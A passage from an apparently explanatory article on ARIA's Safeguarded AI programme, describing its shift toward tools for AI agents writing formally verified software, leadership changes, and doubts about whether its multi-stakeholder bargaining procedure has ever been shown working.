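
The programme has since moved further from the original plan. By 2026, ARIA had dropped its planned work on the machine-learning components and was concentrating on tools that let AI agents write formally verified software. It explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than it had projected. Its applications are mainly in cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects. Nora Ammann is now programme director and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. ARIA did not change the contracts or objectives of its first technical area, which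 includes the work on social choice.

Bargaining matters less for the new focus, because nearly everyone who uses a phone wants its software to be free of exploitable errors. A specification for that software therefore causes few disputes like the one at the dam. ARIA still lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials among its possible applications, where the parties' requirements do conflict.

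Nobody has publicly shown the whole bargaining procedure working on such a case. In 2023, Dalrymple gave his plan about a 30 per cent chance of working in time. One of the two writers of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* later named the complete lack of prototypes as his main concern, and knew of no public result from the AI Objectives Institute's attempt. A trial with two parties, a few verified policies and a published fallback would be far smaller than the original plan and would show whether real stakeholders accept a random draw for dictator as their starting point.
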